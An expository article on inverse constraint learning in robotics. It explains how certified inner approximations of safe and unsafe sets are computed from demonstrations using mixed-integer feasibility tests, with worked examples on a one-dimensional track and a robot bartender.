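# Certified inner approximations of safe and unsafe sets learned from demonstrations

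## Safety constraints known only through demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a robot acquires a skill, or some of the knowledge behind it, from recordings of a person or controller performing a task well. Most work in the field infers the demonstrator's goal, expressed as a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize. Constraint learning instead infers the limits that the demonstrator respected. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the version of the problem covered here, in which several tasks share one unknown safety constraint and the learner sees only safe behaviour. In that paper and its successors, the University of Michigan group aimed, unusually for a learning method, to prove that particular states are safe or unsafe under stated assumptions.

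A good running example is the robot bartender that Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) describe in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*. An arm with seven joints carries a drink from a cabinet, or from another bartender, to a customer at the counter. The arm should take a short path, as measured by the sum, over time steps, of the squared change in the joint angles. The robot is given this measure, but nobody has specified in numbers how far it may tilt the glass before the drink spills, or how close it may come to the customer, who may find a large sweeping motion from above aggressive. Instead, the robot has five recordings of human-guided motions, all of which respect these limits.

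### The forward problem

The method rests on a description of how the recordings came about. Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning the states x₁, x₂, … that the robot passes through and the controls u₁, u₂, … that it applies. For a given task, say from this cabinet to that customer, the demonstrator picks the trajectory with the lowest cost c(ξ) that meets four conditions:

- the dynamics: each state follows from the previous state and control, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ);
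- the start and the goal of the task;
- the constraints that the robot already knows, such as the largest step a joint can make;
- one constraint that the robot does not know.

This is the forward problem, and a demonstration is a recorded solution to it, exact or nearly exact. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the solutions, the cost and the first three conditions, and must infer the fourth. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from the better-known inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward that an unconstrained expert maximizes, whereas inverse constraint learning takes the reward as given and recovers the constraint.

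The unknown constraint rarely depends on the robot's full state. For example, whether a drink spills depends on the three angles of the hand's orientation, not on the seven joint angles that produce it. The forward problem therefore includes a known map from the robot's state and control at each instant to a point k in the space where the constraint is defined. This point, called the constraint state, may be a position, a pose or an angular velocity. The safe set S contains the constraint states that satisfy the true constraint, and the unsafe set A contains all the others.

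Learning S from a few recordings requires assuming something about its shape. The assumed shape, called the parameterization, is given by a function g(k,θ), where θ holds the unknown numbers. A constraint state k is safe when g(k,θ) ≤ 0 and unsafe when g(k,θ) > 0. (Some of the Michigan papers use the opposite sign.) The simplest useful shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a region around the customer that the hand must stay out of, θ lists a lower bound aᵢ and an upper bound bᵢ for each coordinate i, which makes six numbers in three dimensions. Here g(k,θ) is the smallest of all the differences kᵢ − aᵢ and bᵢ − kᵢ, which is positive only when k is strictly inside the box. For the tilt of the glass, the hand must stay within the box, so g(k,θ) is instead the largest of the differences aᵢ − kᵢ and kᵢ − bᵢ. Several boxes together can approximate a more complicated shape.

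### Why not a penalty

A robot could store the same knowledge as a penalty added to its total cost whenever it enters a bad state. Existing inverse reinforcement learning methods could then infer the penalty. But a planner that minimizes total cost will enter a bad state whenever the detour around it would add more cost than the penalty.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, tested a learned penalty in simulation, with a square obstacle on a plane and two demonstrations that go around it. The setup favored the penalty method, because the learner already knew where the obstacle was and had to find only the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.15 per time step inside the obstacle reproduced both demonstrations. With the same penalty but other starts and goals, the planner produced paths that entered the obstacle.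 A larger penalty would have kept those paths out, but every larger penalty fits the two demonstrations equally well, so the learner cannot tell from them how large the penalty must be.

If the penalty is a fixed multiple of the constraint function rather than a constant amount for any violation, there may be no multiplier that works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where the constraint holds with equality. Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives the objective cos x + c sin x, which is concave on the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 violates the constraint. For c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but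 makes cos x as large as possible. No value of c gives arcsin ε. The paper is about deep learning, and it acknowledges that the right multiplier does recover the constrained solution in convex problems. That helps little here, because the free space around an obstacle is not convex.

Another problem, which Chou and colleagues raised in 2018, is that the demonstrator's motive may be unclear. Suppose the arm swings wide of the customer. If the reward contains an unknown penalty, the demonstrator may have made the swing to avoid the penalty, to lower the ordinary cost, or both. A penalty learned from such a demonstration will not transfer well to a task with a different cost.

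The reason to learn a constraint is that it carries over to new tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use an arm that must not spill coffee, wherever the cup starts and wherever it has to go. Because the constraint stays the same when the goal changes, demonstrations of many tasks provide evidence about it, and the robot can apply it to a task that nobody demonstrated. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that, although a learned reward can penalize unsafe behaviour implicitly, rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks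 only if the learner treats safety explicitly.

Learned constraints transfer less reliably to a different robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning tends to recover the states from which failure is inevitable rather than the failures themselves. For example, no safe demonstration will contain a car heading for a wall too fast to stop, even though the car has not yet crashed. Whether a car can stop in time depends on its brakes, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another. The same demonstrations can fit both a constraint that covers only the wall and one that also covers the states from which hitting it is inevitable.

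### Many constraints fit the same recordings

This ambiguity is typical of the problem and extends even to the constraint's shape. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out that a single recorded motion may be consistent with several types of constraint, such as a sliding joint or a hinge. Once the shape is fixed, the demonstrations still don't fully determine θ. Kim and colleagues call the problem "rather ill-posed" because it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits.

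Chou and colleagues counted the unsafe sets consistent with the demonstrations in a small example. The learner has to find a U-shaped unsafe region in a 5 × 5 grid, where each cell is either safe or unsafe. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. One demonstration proves that the cells it crosses are safe, which leaves 262,144 candidates. Four demonstrations leave 256 (2⁸), because eight cells remain uncrossed and any combination of them, including none or all, could be the unsafe set.

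A second kind of evidence comes from paths that score better than the demonstrated one on the task's objective. Any such path that obeys every known constraint must break the unknown one somewhere, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Listing these paths cut the 256 candidates to 3. The count stayed at 3 because the remaining doubt concerns two cells, and no task has a better path that passes through only one of them.

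A learner that returns one of the three survivors labels all 25 cells, but the data determine only 23 of those labels. The other two are guesses, and the map doesn't mark them as such. A reader could identify them by hand in a grid this small, but a robot with a map in a dozen dimensions could not, and it would treat guessed cells the same as proved ones when planning a path.

Researchers disagree about how much exact recovery of the constraint matters. Kim and colleagues consider it a distraction on realistic problems because it requires strong assumptions. They prove instead that a robot trained under their learned constraint earns at least the expert's reward, and that its expected violation of the true constraint exceeds the expert's by no more than a bound that shrinks with training. This guarantee is useful and holds even if the expert is suboptimal, but it covers only expected behaviour.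 It does not establish whether the hand may pass through one particular point on the way to a new customer.

More and better demonstrations also help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Learned constraints have also become more flexible. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a neural network to represent a constraint of unknown form on robots with unknown dynamics. They report better recovery and safer behaviour in simulation than earlier offline learning methods, but their method still outputs a single fitted constraint.

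The alternative is to keep every θ that fits all the demonstrations and everything the learner can validly infer from them, rather than choose one. These θ form the consistent parameter set, F. If g(k,θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F, then k must be safe, given the data and the assumed shape. If g(k,θ) > 0 for every θ in F, then k must be unsafe under the same assumptions. If F contains a θ of each sort, k is undecided.

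### Two errors and a third answer

If a learner classifies an unsafe state as safe, the robot bartender may drive the glass into a customer. The opposite mistake is less serious: the robot takes a detour, or the planner reports that there is no path when there is one. This difference may tempt designers to forbid every state that no demonstration visited, but a bartender under that rule can only replay its five recordings and cannot serve a customer on a new stool. Kim and colleagues note that earlier methods often ended up forbidding all unvisited states.

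A method with only two labels must mark every undecided state as safe or unsafe, which risks treating an unsafe state as safe or a safe state as unsafe. A third label for undecided states lets the planner avoid them whenever some path allows it. If no path does, the planner can stop and request another demonstration, or proceed along a path flagged as unproved.

The other two labels can be trusted because each covers an inner approximation, a set contained in the set it approximates. The certified safe set consists of the states that are safe under every θ in F. If the true θ is in F, these states are also safe under the true constraint, so the certified safe set is an inner approximation of S. By the same reasoning, the certified unsafe set is an inner approximation of A.

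On a one-dimensional track, the unsafe set can be a single interval, a form that Chou and colleagues use. The numbers here are added for illustration. In this example, the true unsafe interval runs from 3 to 7. Demonstrations have visited 2 and 8, and evidence from paths that score better on the task objective has shown that 4 and 6 are unsafe. Any interval that fits this evidence must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 8. Everything from 4 to 6 is therefore certified unsafe, and everything up to 2 or from 8 onwards is certified safe, including points far from any demonstration. The stretches from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 8 are undecided.

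A plan that stays at or below 2 is safe, because the certified safe set lies inside the true one. The robot can rule out any plan that touches 5, which is certainly unsafe. A plan that goes to 2.5 is safe, since the true unsafe interval starts at 3, but the robot can't prove it. Lying outside the certified unsafe set doesn't prove that 2.5 is safe, because 3.5 is also outside that set and is unsafe. Chou and colleagues use the term "not definitely unsafe" for a plan that leaves the certified safe set but avoids the certified unsafe set.

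An empty inner approximation is always correct, so an evaluation must also consider coverage, which is how much of the true set the certified set fills. The usual measure is intersection over union, the size of the two sets' overlap divided by the size of the two combined. For the unsafe interval on the track, it is 2/4, or one half.

### Mixed-integer programs

F usually contains infinitely many values of θ, so a computer can't check them individually. The Michigan papers instead describe F by a list of conditions and pass the list to a solver. For boxes and similar shapes, the list is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which all conditions are linear but some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. These variables are needed to express "or". For example, the point (3, 5) lies outside an unknown box in the plane exactly when 3 ≤ a₁, 3 ≥ b₁, 5 ≤ a₂ or 5 ≥ b₂, and no single set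 of linear conditions on the box captures that choice. Each alternative is therefore given a variable z that is 0 or 1, and 3 ≤ a₁ becomes 3 ≤ a₁ + M(1 − z₁), where M is a very large number. If z₁ is 1, this is the original condition, and if z₁ is 0, M makes it hold whatever a₁ is. Requiring the four z variables to add up to at least 1 ensures that at least one alternative holds.

This big-M formulation is still used. Zhang and colleagues describe using it with off-the-shelf solvers such as Gurobi as the common way to recover a constraint of known form, and as efficient and exact for certain constraints with few parameters. A solver that finishes such a program either finds values that meet every condition or determines that none exist. If one of the conditions is that a given state is unsafe, and no values meet them all, then the state is certified safe.

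## Proving a state safe or unsafe by an infeasible program

We can run this test by hand on the one-dimensional track. Let its positions run from 0 to 10, and let θ be the two ends, a and b, of an open unsafe interval, so that g(k,θ) is the smaller of k − a and b − k. As before, the true interval is (3, 7). The learner is not given this interval but has evidence that 4 and 6 are unsafe. Demonstrations have visited 1, 2, 8 and 9.

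### The consistent parameter set

Each of these six facts puts a condition on a and b. The unsafe states 4 and 6 must both lie strictly inside the interval, so a < 4 and b > 6. A safe state k must lie outside it, so either k ≤ a or k ≥ b. For the state 2, the second alternative would put b at or below 2, which contradicts b > 6, so 2 ≤ a. For the state 8, the first alternative contradicts a < 4, so b ≤ 8. The visits to 1 and 9 add nothing, because an interval that contains 4 and leaves out 2 and 8 leaves out 1 and 9 as well. The consistent parameter set is therefore

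F = {(a, b) : 2 ≤ a < 4 and 6 < b ≤ 8}.

In the (a, b) plane, F is a square centred at the true pair (3, 7).

Chou and colleagues gave the general definition in 2019. A value of θ belongs to F if g(k,θ) ≤ 0 for every state k on every demonstration, and if every trajectory known to be unsafe contains at least one state k with g(k,θ) > 0. The second condition is weaker than the evidence on the track, because the learner usually knows only that a path broke the constraint somewhere. The assumed shape can sometimes make up for this. Suppose the learner knew that 6 is unsafe and that a path through 3 and 4 is unsafe, but not which of those two states broke the constraint. An interval that contains 3 and 6 also contains 4, so 4 is unsafe either way, and F is the same square as before.

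The two certified sets are intersections over F:

- certified safe set = ⋂ {k : g(k,θ) ≤ 0}, over all θ in F;
- certified unsafe set = ⋂ {k : g(k,θ) > 0}, over all θ in F.

On the track, the left end a and the right end b can come arbitrarily close to 4 and 6, respectively, without reaching them, so the intersection of the intervals in F is [4, 6]. The widest interval, (2, 8), contains all the others, so the points outside every interval are those in [0, 2] and [8, 10].

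For the robot bartender, θ consists of 15 numbers: edges of the bar top and the cabinet, the permitted range of each of the hand's three angles, and the limits of the region around the customer. The feasibility test classifies a single state without constructing F, which here is a set in 15 dimensions.

### Two questions about one state

To test a state k, the learner first adds the condition g(k,θ) > 0, meaning that k is unsafe, to the list of conditions that define F. If the solver proves that no θ satisfies the longer list, k belongs to the certified safe set. Otherwise, the learner replaces the added condition with g(k,θ) ≤ 0, meaning that k is safe. If the solver proves that no θ satisfies this second list, k belongs to the certified unsafe set. If both lists have solutions, k is undecided.

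No demonstration visited the state 0.5. It would be unsafe only if a were below 0.5, but F requires a ≥ 2. This makes the program infeasible, so 0.5 is safe.

State 5 can be unsafe, for instance with a = 3 and b = 7. It would be safe only if a ≥ 5 or b ≤ 5, but F requires a < 4 and b > 6. The second program is therefore infeasible, so 5 is unsafe.

For the state 3, both programs have solutions. The state is unsafe with a = 2 and b = 7, and safe with a = 3.5 and b = 7. It is in fact safe, because 3 is an endpoint of the true interval, which is open, but this cannot be determined from the data. Each solution is a complete constraint that fits all the data recorded so far, so an engineer can compare the two to see what is still undetermined and choose the next demonstration accordingly.

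The two programs can both be infeasible only if F is empty. If a demonstration passed through 5, for example, no interval would fit the data, and both programs would be infeasible for every state. Software that stopped after the first test would then certify the whole track as safe. It should therefore solve the original constraints once, without the constraint that tests a state, before it accepts any certificate.

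A certificate also requires proof that no solution exists, so a state stays undecided if a local optimizer fails to find a solution or a mixed-integer solver runs out of time. Mixed-integer solvers can supply this proof. Chou and colleagues also mention satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers for constraints built from linear inequalities, and a related method for convex constraints. SMT solvers decide whether a logical combination of conditions can hold.

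Finding all the unsafe sets that fit the data can require an exhaustive search. In their 2019 journal article, Chou and colleagues instead test each grid cell separately by forcing it to be safe and checking whether the solver still finds a solution. This takes one program per cell, and the programs can run in parallel. A 5 × 5 grid has 33.5 million possible unsafe sets but needs at most 25 programs.

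The programs can still be slow. In their 2020 bartender experiment, Chou and colleagues needed an average of 16.4 seconds to test a single state on a laptop. Those programs contain many unknowns besides θ, such as the multipliers that express the local optimality of a demonstration. θ then belongs to F if at least one choice of the other unknowns satisfies all the conditions together with it. The test needs no change, because the solver searches over all the unknowns at once. When the demonstrator's cost function is also partly unknown, its parameters join the other unknowns, and a certificate holds for every cost function that fits the demonstrations.

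The constraint may also be quite complicated as a function of k, since k is a known number by the time the solver starts. One of the 2020 examples, in a plane with coordinates x and y, uses

g = 2(x⁴ + y⁴) − 5(x³ + y³) + 5(x − 1)³ + 5(y + 1)³ − θ.

The boundary between the safe and unsafe sets is strongly curved, but at the point (1, 1) the formula reduces to 34 − θ, which is linear in the one unknown, θ. Chou and colleagues recovered both sets in full from two demonstrations.

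### Why a certificate is true

The proof is short. Write θ* for the true value of θ.

1. The true constraint has the assumed shape, so θ* exists: a state k is safe exactly when g(k,θ*) ≤ 0.
2. The demonstrator stayed in the safe set, so θ* satisfies the conditions that come from the demonstrations.
3. Every path that the learner inferred to be unsafe really does break the constraint, so θ* satisfies those conditions too. Hence θ* is in F.
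4. Suppose the solver proves that k is unsafe under no θ in F. Since θ* is in F, k is not unsafe under θ*, and so k is safe.

Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in the fourth step gives the proof for the certified unsafe set. The fourth step uses only logic, so all the assumptions are in the first three. If an assumption fails, θ* may not be in F, and a certificate can be false.

The proof involves no probabilities and holds for any number of demonstrations, even one. But it does not show how large the certified sets will be, and after one uninformative demonstration they may contain little more than the states the robot passed through.

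The 2019 theorem adds a condition on the number M in the mixed-integer program. If M is too small, an alternative that the solver has switched off still constrains θ. On the track, the visit to 1 requires 1 ≤ a or b ≤ 1. With M = 5.5, the solver enforces the first alternative, but the second loosens only to b ≤ 6.5. The visit to 9 likewise forces a ≥ 3.5. The true pair (3, 7) violates both constraints, so the program excludes it and the test certifies the unsafe state 3.2 as safe. Any M of at least 9 prevents this error, because b − 1 and 9 − a cannot exceed 9 on a track from 0 to 10. In general, Chou and colleagues require M to be larger than any value the linear expressions can take over the data and the allowed values of θ.

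In 2019 they also checked certificates against a known constraint, using a simulated arm with seven joints. The safe set was a six-dimensional box of hand positions and orientations, and an optimizer generated seven demonstrations. All of the method's certificates were correct. A neural network trained on the same trajectories did worse, and its accuracy fluctuated as demonstrations were added, even though the researchers scored it only on states the method had certified. They attribute this to the network fitting just one constraint, and only approximately. Because the experiment was built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the method's perfect score mainly shows that the software does what the proof requires.

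### A larger F certifies less

If B and C are sets of values of θ and C contains B, then every state that is unsafe under all of C is also unsafe under all of B, because every value in B is also in C. The same holds for safe states. By this monotonicity lemma, enlarging F never adds states to the certified sets, and shrinking F never removes any.

On the track, suppose the learner did not know that 4 is unsafe. Then a could be anything from 2 up to, but not including, 6. F would be twice as large, and the certified unsafe set would shrink from [4, 6] to the single point 6. The certified safe set would not change. If instead a new demonstration visits 2.8, a must be at least 2.8, and the certified safe stretch on the left grows from [0, 2] to [0, 2.8].

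New data only add conditions, so a certificate stays valid as long as the data are correct. A robot can therefore store certified regions and keep using them after new demonstrations arrive. A learner that refits a single constraint may classify a state as safe, then as unsafe after the next fit.

The lemma also allows the conditions to be loosened when the exact ones are too hard for the solver. Sometimes, for instance, they multiply two unknown continuous quantities, which no linear program can express exactly. Chou and colleagues replace each such product with a new variable that can take values the product could not. The loosened program has more solutions than the exact one, so its F contains the exact F, and anything it certifies would also be certified by the exact program. It can't be used to recover θ, since some of its solutions correspond to no real constraint, but it can still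 be used to check whether a state is safe.

On the track, a crude solver might establish only that a lies from 1.5 up to 4.5 and b from 5.5 up to 8.5. It would certify everything from 4.5 to 5.5 as unsafe, and everything up to 1.5 or from 8.5 onwards as safe. These certificates are correct, but the data support larger safe and unsafe sets. An approximation that instead excludes part of F is dangerous because it may exclude θ*, as happened with M = 5.5.

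### States that no demonstration visited

The test certifies that 0.5 is safe and 5 is unsafe, even though no demonstration visited 0.5 and no path known to be unsafe gave direct evidence about 5. It can do this because the unsafe set is a single interval. An interval that contains 4 and 6 must also contain 5, and an interval that contains 4 but not 2 cannot contain 0.5.

If the learner allows two intervals instead of one, the same six facts certify only the four visited points as safe and only the points 4 and 6 as unsafe. One interval can cover 4 and 6 while the other covers a small stretch around 0.5, so 0.5 may be unsafe. Alternatively, one interval can cover only a neighbourhood of 4 and the other only a neighbourhood of 6, so 5 may be safe. This shrinkage is another instance of the monotonicity lemma, since every single interval is also a case of two intervals in which one is empty.

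A grid is the extreme case. Its cells are independent, so, as Chou and colleagues point out, learning that one cell is safe or unsafe can never prove that another is safe. Only cells that a demonstration crossed can be labeled safe. A grid therefore assumes little about shape, though its cells still have to line up with the true boundary, but it is unworkable in many dimensions. With ten cells along each axis, the six-dimensional space of hand poses has a million cells, and a handful of demonstrations would cross a tiny fraction of them.

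The certificate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape, and it can be wrong if that shape is wrong. Assume, for example, that the safe tilts of the bartender's glass form a box with sides parallel to the axes. One demonstration tilts the glass 4 degrees forward only, and another tilts it 3 degrees sideways only (the angles are illustrative). Any such box that contains both tilts also contains the combined tilt of 4 degrees forward and 3 degrees sideways, so the test certifies the combined tilt as safe. But a full glass may well spill when it tilts both ways at once. In that case the true safe set has rounded corners, so it isn't a box and the first step of the proof fails.

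### From single states to boxes

There are infinitely many states, so testing them singly cannot map a region. Chou and colleagues get a whole neighbourhood from one program, which they call volume extraction. Around a query state k, the program looks for the nearest state k′ that some θ in F classifies differently from what the learner hopes to certify. To certify a region as unsafe, it takes this form:

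- minimize ε, over all choices of ε, k′ and θ,
- subject to: θ is in F;
- k′ᵢ lies within ε of kᵢ in every coordinate i;
- g(k′,θ) ≤ 0, meaning that k′ is safe under θ.

The second condition confines k′ to a box centred on k that extends ε in both directions along each axis. Every smaller box around k lies entirely in the certified unsafe set. Otherwise it would contain a state that is safe under some θ in F, and that state and θ would have solved the program with a smaller ε. Replacing the last condition with g(k′,θ) > 0 gives the version that certifies a safe region.

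A state k′ is safe under some interval in F if k′ ≤ a or k′ ≥ b. The largest values of a are just under 4, so the nearest such state to the left of the query state 5 is just over 1 away. The smallest values of b are just above 6, so the distance on the right is the same. The program gives ε = 1, a limit that ε approaches but doesn't reach because 4 and 6 are themselves unsafe. Every box around 5 with a half-width below 1 is certified unsafe, and together these boxes cover the open interval from 4 to 6. Single-state tests certify the two endpoints separately.

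A query near the edge of a certified region gets a smaller box. Querying 4.5 gives ε = 0.5, so the box covers only 4 to 5. Querying 3, which is undecided, gives ε = 0 whether the learner is trying to prove it safe or unsafe.

If a mixed-integer solver stops before it finishes minimizing ε, the learner can certify only boxes smaller than the solver's proved lower bound on the minimum. The best ε found so far may be too large, since a nearer counterexample may exist.

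Repeating the program from different query states gives a collection of certified boxes. Their union is also certified, because every state in it lies in at least one box and so has the same label under every element of F. Certification applies to each state separately, so the boxes can overlap or have gaps between them. By the monotonicity lemma, the union can also include boxes computed before the latest demonstration. In the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues used this method with randomly chosen query states to map a diagonal I-shaped region.

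Volume extraction restricts the constraint function g more than a single-state test does, because k′ is an unknown rather than a fixed value like k. For the program to remain a mixed-integer linear one, g must be linear or piecewise linear in the state as well as in θ. Boxes meet this requirement because their conditions only compare a coordinate with a bound. The fourth-degree curve does not, and for such constraints Chou and colleagues offer only the single-state test. Where both programs are available, extracting a box does not necessarily take longer. In the bartender experiment, extraction took 12.1 seconds on average and a single-state test took 16.4, although each average covers only ten queries.

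### Shortcuts for boxes and convex sets

Covering a long, thin region with cubes is inefficient. A cube inside a strip 10 units long and 0.1 wide can be at most 0.1 across, so filling the strip takes a hundred cubes. In six dimensions the number gets much larger. For common shapes, an appendix to the 2019 paper gives faster methods, and Chou and colleagues used the one for boxes in all their high-dimensional experiments.

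Suppose first that the unsafe set is a single box with sides parallel to the axes. The intersection of such boxes is also a box, so the certified unsafe set is a box, and the learner only has to find its faces. It starts from any state it has certified as unsafe and moves along one coordinate at a time. The certified states on each line form a single interval, so the learner can find each end by binary search. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. On the track, a search from 5 down to 0 does not certify 2.5 or 3.75 but certifies 4.375 and 4.0625, closing in on 4. Ten tests locate a face to about a thousandth of the range. A six-dimensional box has twelve faces, so 120 tests locate them all.

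The certified safe set is harder to find when the unsafe set is the box. It is the part of space outside every box in F, and the union of several boxes is generally not a box. Suppose F contains just two candidates in the plane, a flat one with x from 1 to 5 and y from 2 to 3, and a tall one with x from 2 to 3 and y from 1 to 5. Together they form a cross. The shortcut takes the smallest box that contains the cross, with both coordinates from 1 to 5, and certifies everything outside it as safe.

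To find the enclosing box, the learner again starts from a certified unsafe state, here any point where the two candidates overlap. It searches outwards along each coordinate until the test certifies a state as safe. This search finds the full extent of the cross because the starting point lies in every candidate, so the line through it crosses each one from one face to the opposite face. The learner cannot use this shortcut if it has not certified any state as unsafe.

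The shortcut also omits some states that are certified safe by definition. The enclosing box has an area of 16 and the cross an area of 7, so the shortcut misses an area of 9 in the corners. Testing the single state (4.5, 4.5) would still certify that state. A planner that needs to pass through a corner can run such tests, or extract cubes there, and add the results to the union.

For convex unsafe sets of other shapes, the learner can take any collection of certified unsafe states and certify their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, as unsafe too. Under every θ in F, the unsafe set is convex and contains all these states, so it contains the hull. For example, if three points in a plane are certified unsafe, so is the triangle between them. The hull is usually smaller than the full certified unsafe set, but computing it requires no further calls to the solver.

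All of this works in reverse when the safe set is a box or convex, as with the tilt of the glass. The demonstrated states are then certified safe from the start, and so is the smallest box containing them or their convex hull. This rule does not apply when the unsafe set is convex. On the track, 2 and 8 are both safe, but that does not certify 5 as safe, even though it lies between them.

### Version spaces and selective classification

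In machine learning, sets like F are called version spaces. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described a method that tracks all the rules consistent with the training examples so far and eliminates those that conflict with a new example. Mitchell applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Chou and colleagues draw the connection to version spaces, with the possible unsafe sets as the hypotheses and the safe and unsafe trajectories as the examples.

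An unsafe trajectory is an ambiguous example because its label applies to the whole path and does not identify which state made it unsafe. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended version spaces to this general kind of ambiguous data by intersecting them instead of eliminating candidates. F is also an intersection, taken over the sets of θ values compatible with each demonstration and each unsafe path.

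The rule of answering only when all of F agrees has been studied in selective classification, where a classifier may decline to label an input. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe a "consistent selective strategy" that labels an input only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label. If the learner considers the true hypothesis and the labels contain no errors, the strategy never gives a wrong label, for the same reason that a certificate is true.

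They also prove that no other learner guaranteed never to err can answer more often. On the track, the intervals (2, 7) and (3.5, 7) both fit the six facts and the assumed shape, but only the first contains the state 3. A learner that labels 3 either safe or unsafe could therefore be wrong. Certifying more states would require more data or stronger assumptions, whatever the algorithm.

For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener implement the strategy with two checks. They add the new input to the training data, first with a positive label and then with a negative one, and check each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If both checks succeed, the classifier declines to answer. These are the same two checks as in the feasibility test, and again the learner runs them only when a new input arrives,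 without computing the whole region of agreement in advance.

A more common way to decide when to abstain is to compute a confidence score and answer only when it exceeds a threshold. F can supply such a score. Chou and colleagues suggest drawing values of θ at random from F to estimate how likely each state is to be unsafe. If all pairs in the square are equally likely, the undecided state 3 is unsafe with probability one half, and 2.5 with probability one quarter. These probabilities depend on how one writes the parameter. If the square of a is uniformly distributed instead of a itself, the probability for 3 falls to 5/12, but the certified sets stay the same. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that thresholding such scores does not give the optimal rule for abstaining. A score may still help a planner choose between two undecided routes, but a low probability of being unsafe does not prove a route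 safe.

Their results on coverage, which they define as the probability that the classifier answers, are less encouraging for robots. With N hypotheses and m random training examples, the bound on the share of inputs that the strategy declines to label is proportional to N/m. A 5 × 5 grid allows 33.5 million unsafe sets, so the bound would be vacuous for any realistic number of demonstrations. With infinitely many hypotheses, as in any continuous parameterization, there is no guarantee in general. For example, suppose that all inputs lie on a circle and the classifier separates them with a straight line. If every point seen so far has a positive label, a line can still separate any single unseen point from all the others, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on every new input.

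Coverage can still be guaranteed for some distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for linear classifiers whose inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, coverage approaches 100 percent as the number of examples grows. Their proof requires examples drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. Demonstrations do not meet this requirement, because the demonstrator chooses the tasks, consecutive states on a path are close together, and a short path around an obstacle may stay close to one side and never go near the other.

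## Evidence from cheaper trajectories that were not taken

A demonstrator who respects the constraint never enters the unsafe set, so no recording contains an unsafe state. The learner still needs facts such as "4 and 6 are unsafe" on the track. Without them, a constraint that forbids nothing fits all the data, and the test can't certify any state as unsafe. In 2018, Chou and colleagues proposed getting these facts from trajectories that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. The inference has three premises:

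1. The demonstration is globally optimal, meaning that no trajectory that completes the same task and meets every constraint, known or unknown, costs less.
2. The learner knows the cost function.
3. Another trajectory completes the task, meets every known constraint and costs less than the demonstration.

The other trajectory must therefore violate the unknown constraint in at least one state. Otherwise it would meet every constraint at a lower cost, and the demonstration would not be optimal.

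Each premise rules out some other explanation for the demonstrator's choice. A demonstrator who compared only nearby paths may have overlooked a shorter, safe route on the far side of an obstacle. One who dislikes sharp turns as well as long paths may have rejected a short path because of its turns, and a learner that counts only length would wrongly infer a constraint. The demonstrator also could not have taken a path that needs more torque than the motors can supply.

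Suppose a robot moves in the plane from (0, 0) to (3, 0) in three steps, none longer than 2. Its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, and the constraint applies only to the points where the robot lands. The demonstration goes through (1, 1) and (2, 1) and costs 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Going straight through (1, 0) and (2, 0) would cost 3 and break no known limit. Therefore at least one of (1, 0) and (2, 0) is unsafe.

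### At least one state is unsafe

In general, a cheaper trajectory through the constraint states k₁, …, k_T gives the condition

g(k₁,θ) > 0 or g(k₂,θ) > 0 or … or g(k_T,θ) > 0.

A cheaper trajectory that was not taken is weak evidence when it crosses many cells. Chou and colleagues quantify this on a grid. If the trajectory crosses T cells and the first and last are safe, then at least one of the T − 2 cells in between must be unsafe. This eliminates only the candidate unsafe sets that contain none of those cells, which for a path of ten cells is at most one candidate in 256.

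Lower-cost trajectories are much more informative when they depart from the demonstration at fewer points. Suppose moving one point of the demonstration lowers its cost. The demonstrator visited all the other points, so they are safe and the new point must be unsafe. On a grid, this can eliminate half of the remaining candidates.

In the example, the first two steps of the demonstration have a total cost of 3. If (2, 1) stays fixed and only the first waypoint moves, the new waypoint lowers this cost exactly when it lies less than 0.5 from the point (1, 0.5). Every state in that disc is therefore unsafe. Moving only the second waypoint shows the same for a disc around (2, 0.5). This single three-step demonstration thus proves both discs unsafe without any assumption about the shape of the unsafe set.

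The learner can examine a short stretch of a trajectory on its own only if lowering the cost of that stretch always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. Costs that add up over time steps, such as path length or energy, have this property. If the cost were the longest single step, shortening the steps in one stretch might leave the trajectory's cost unchanged, and the new trajectory might be safe. With such a cost, the learner has to compare complete trajectories. The robot's dynamics can also prevent the learner from examining a stretch on its own, because a heavy vehicle may be unable to change one point of its path without changing the points that follow.

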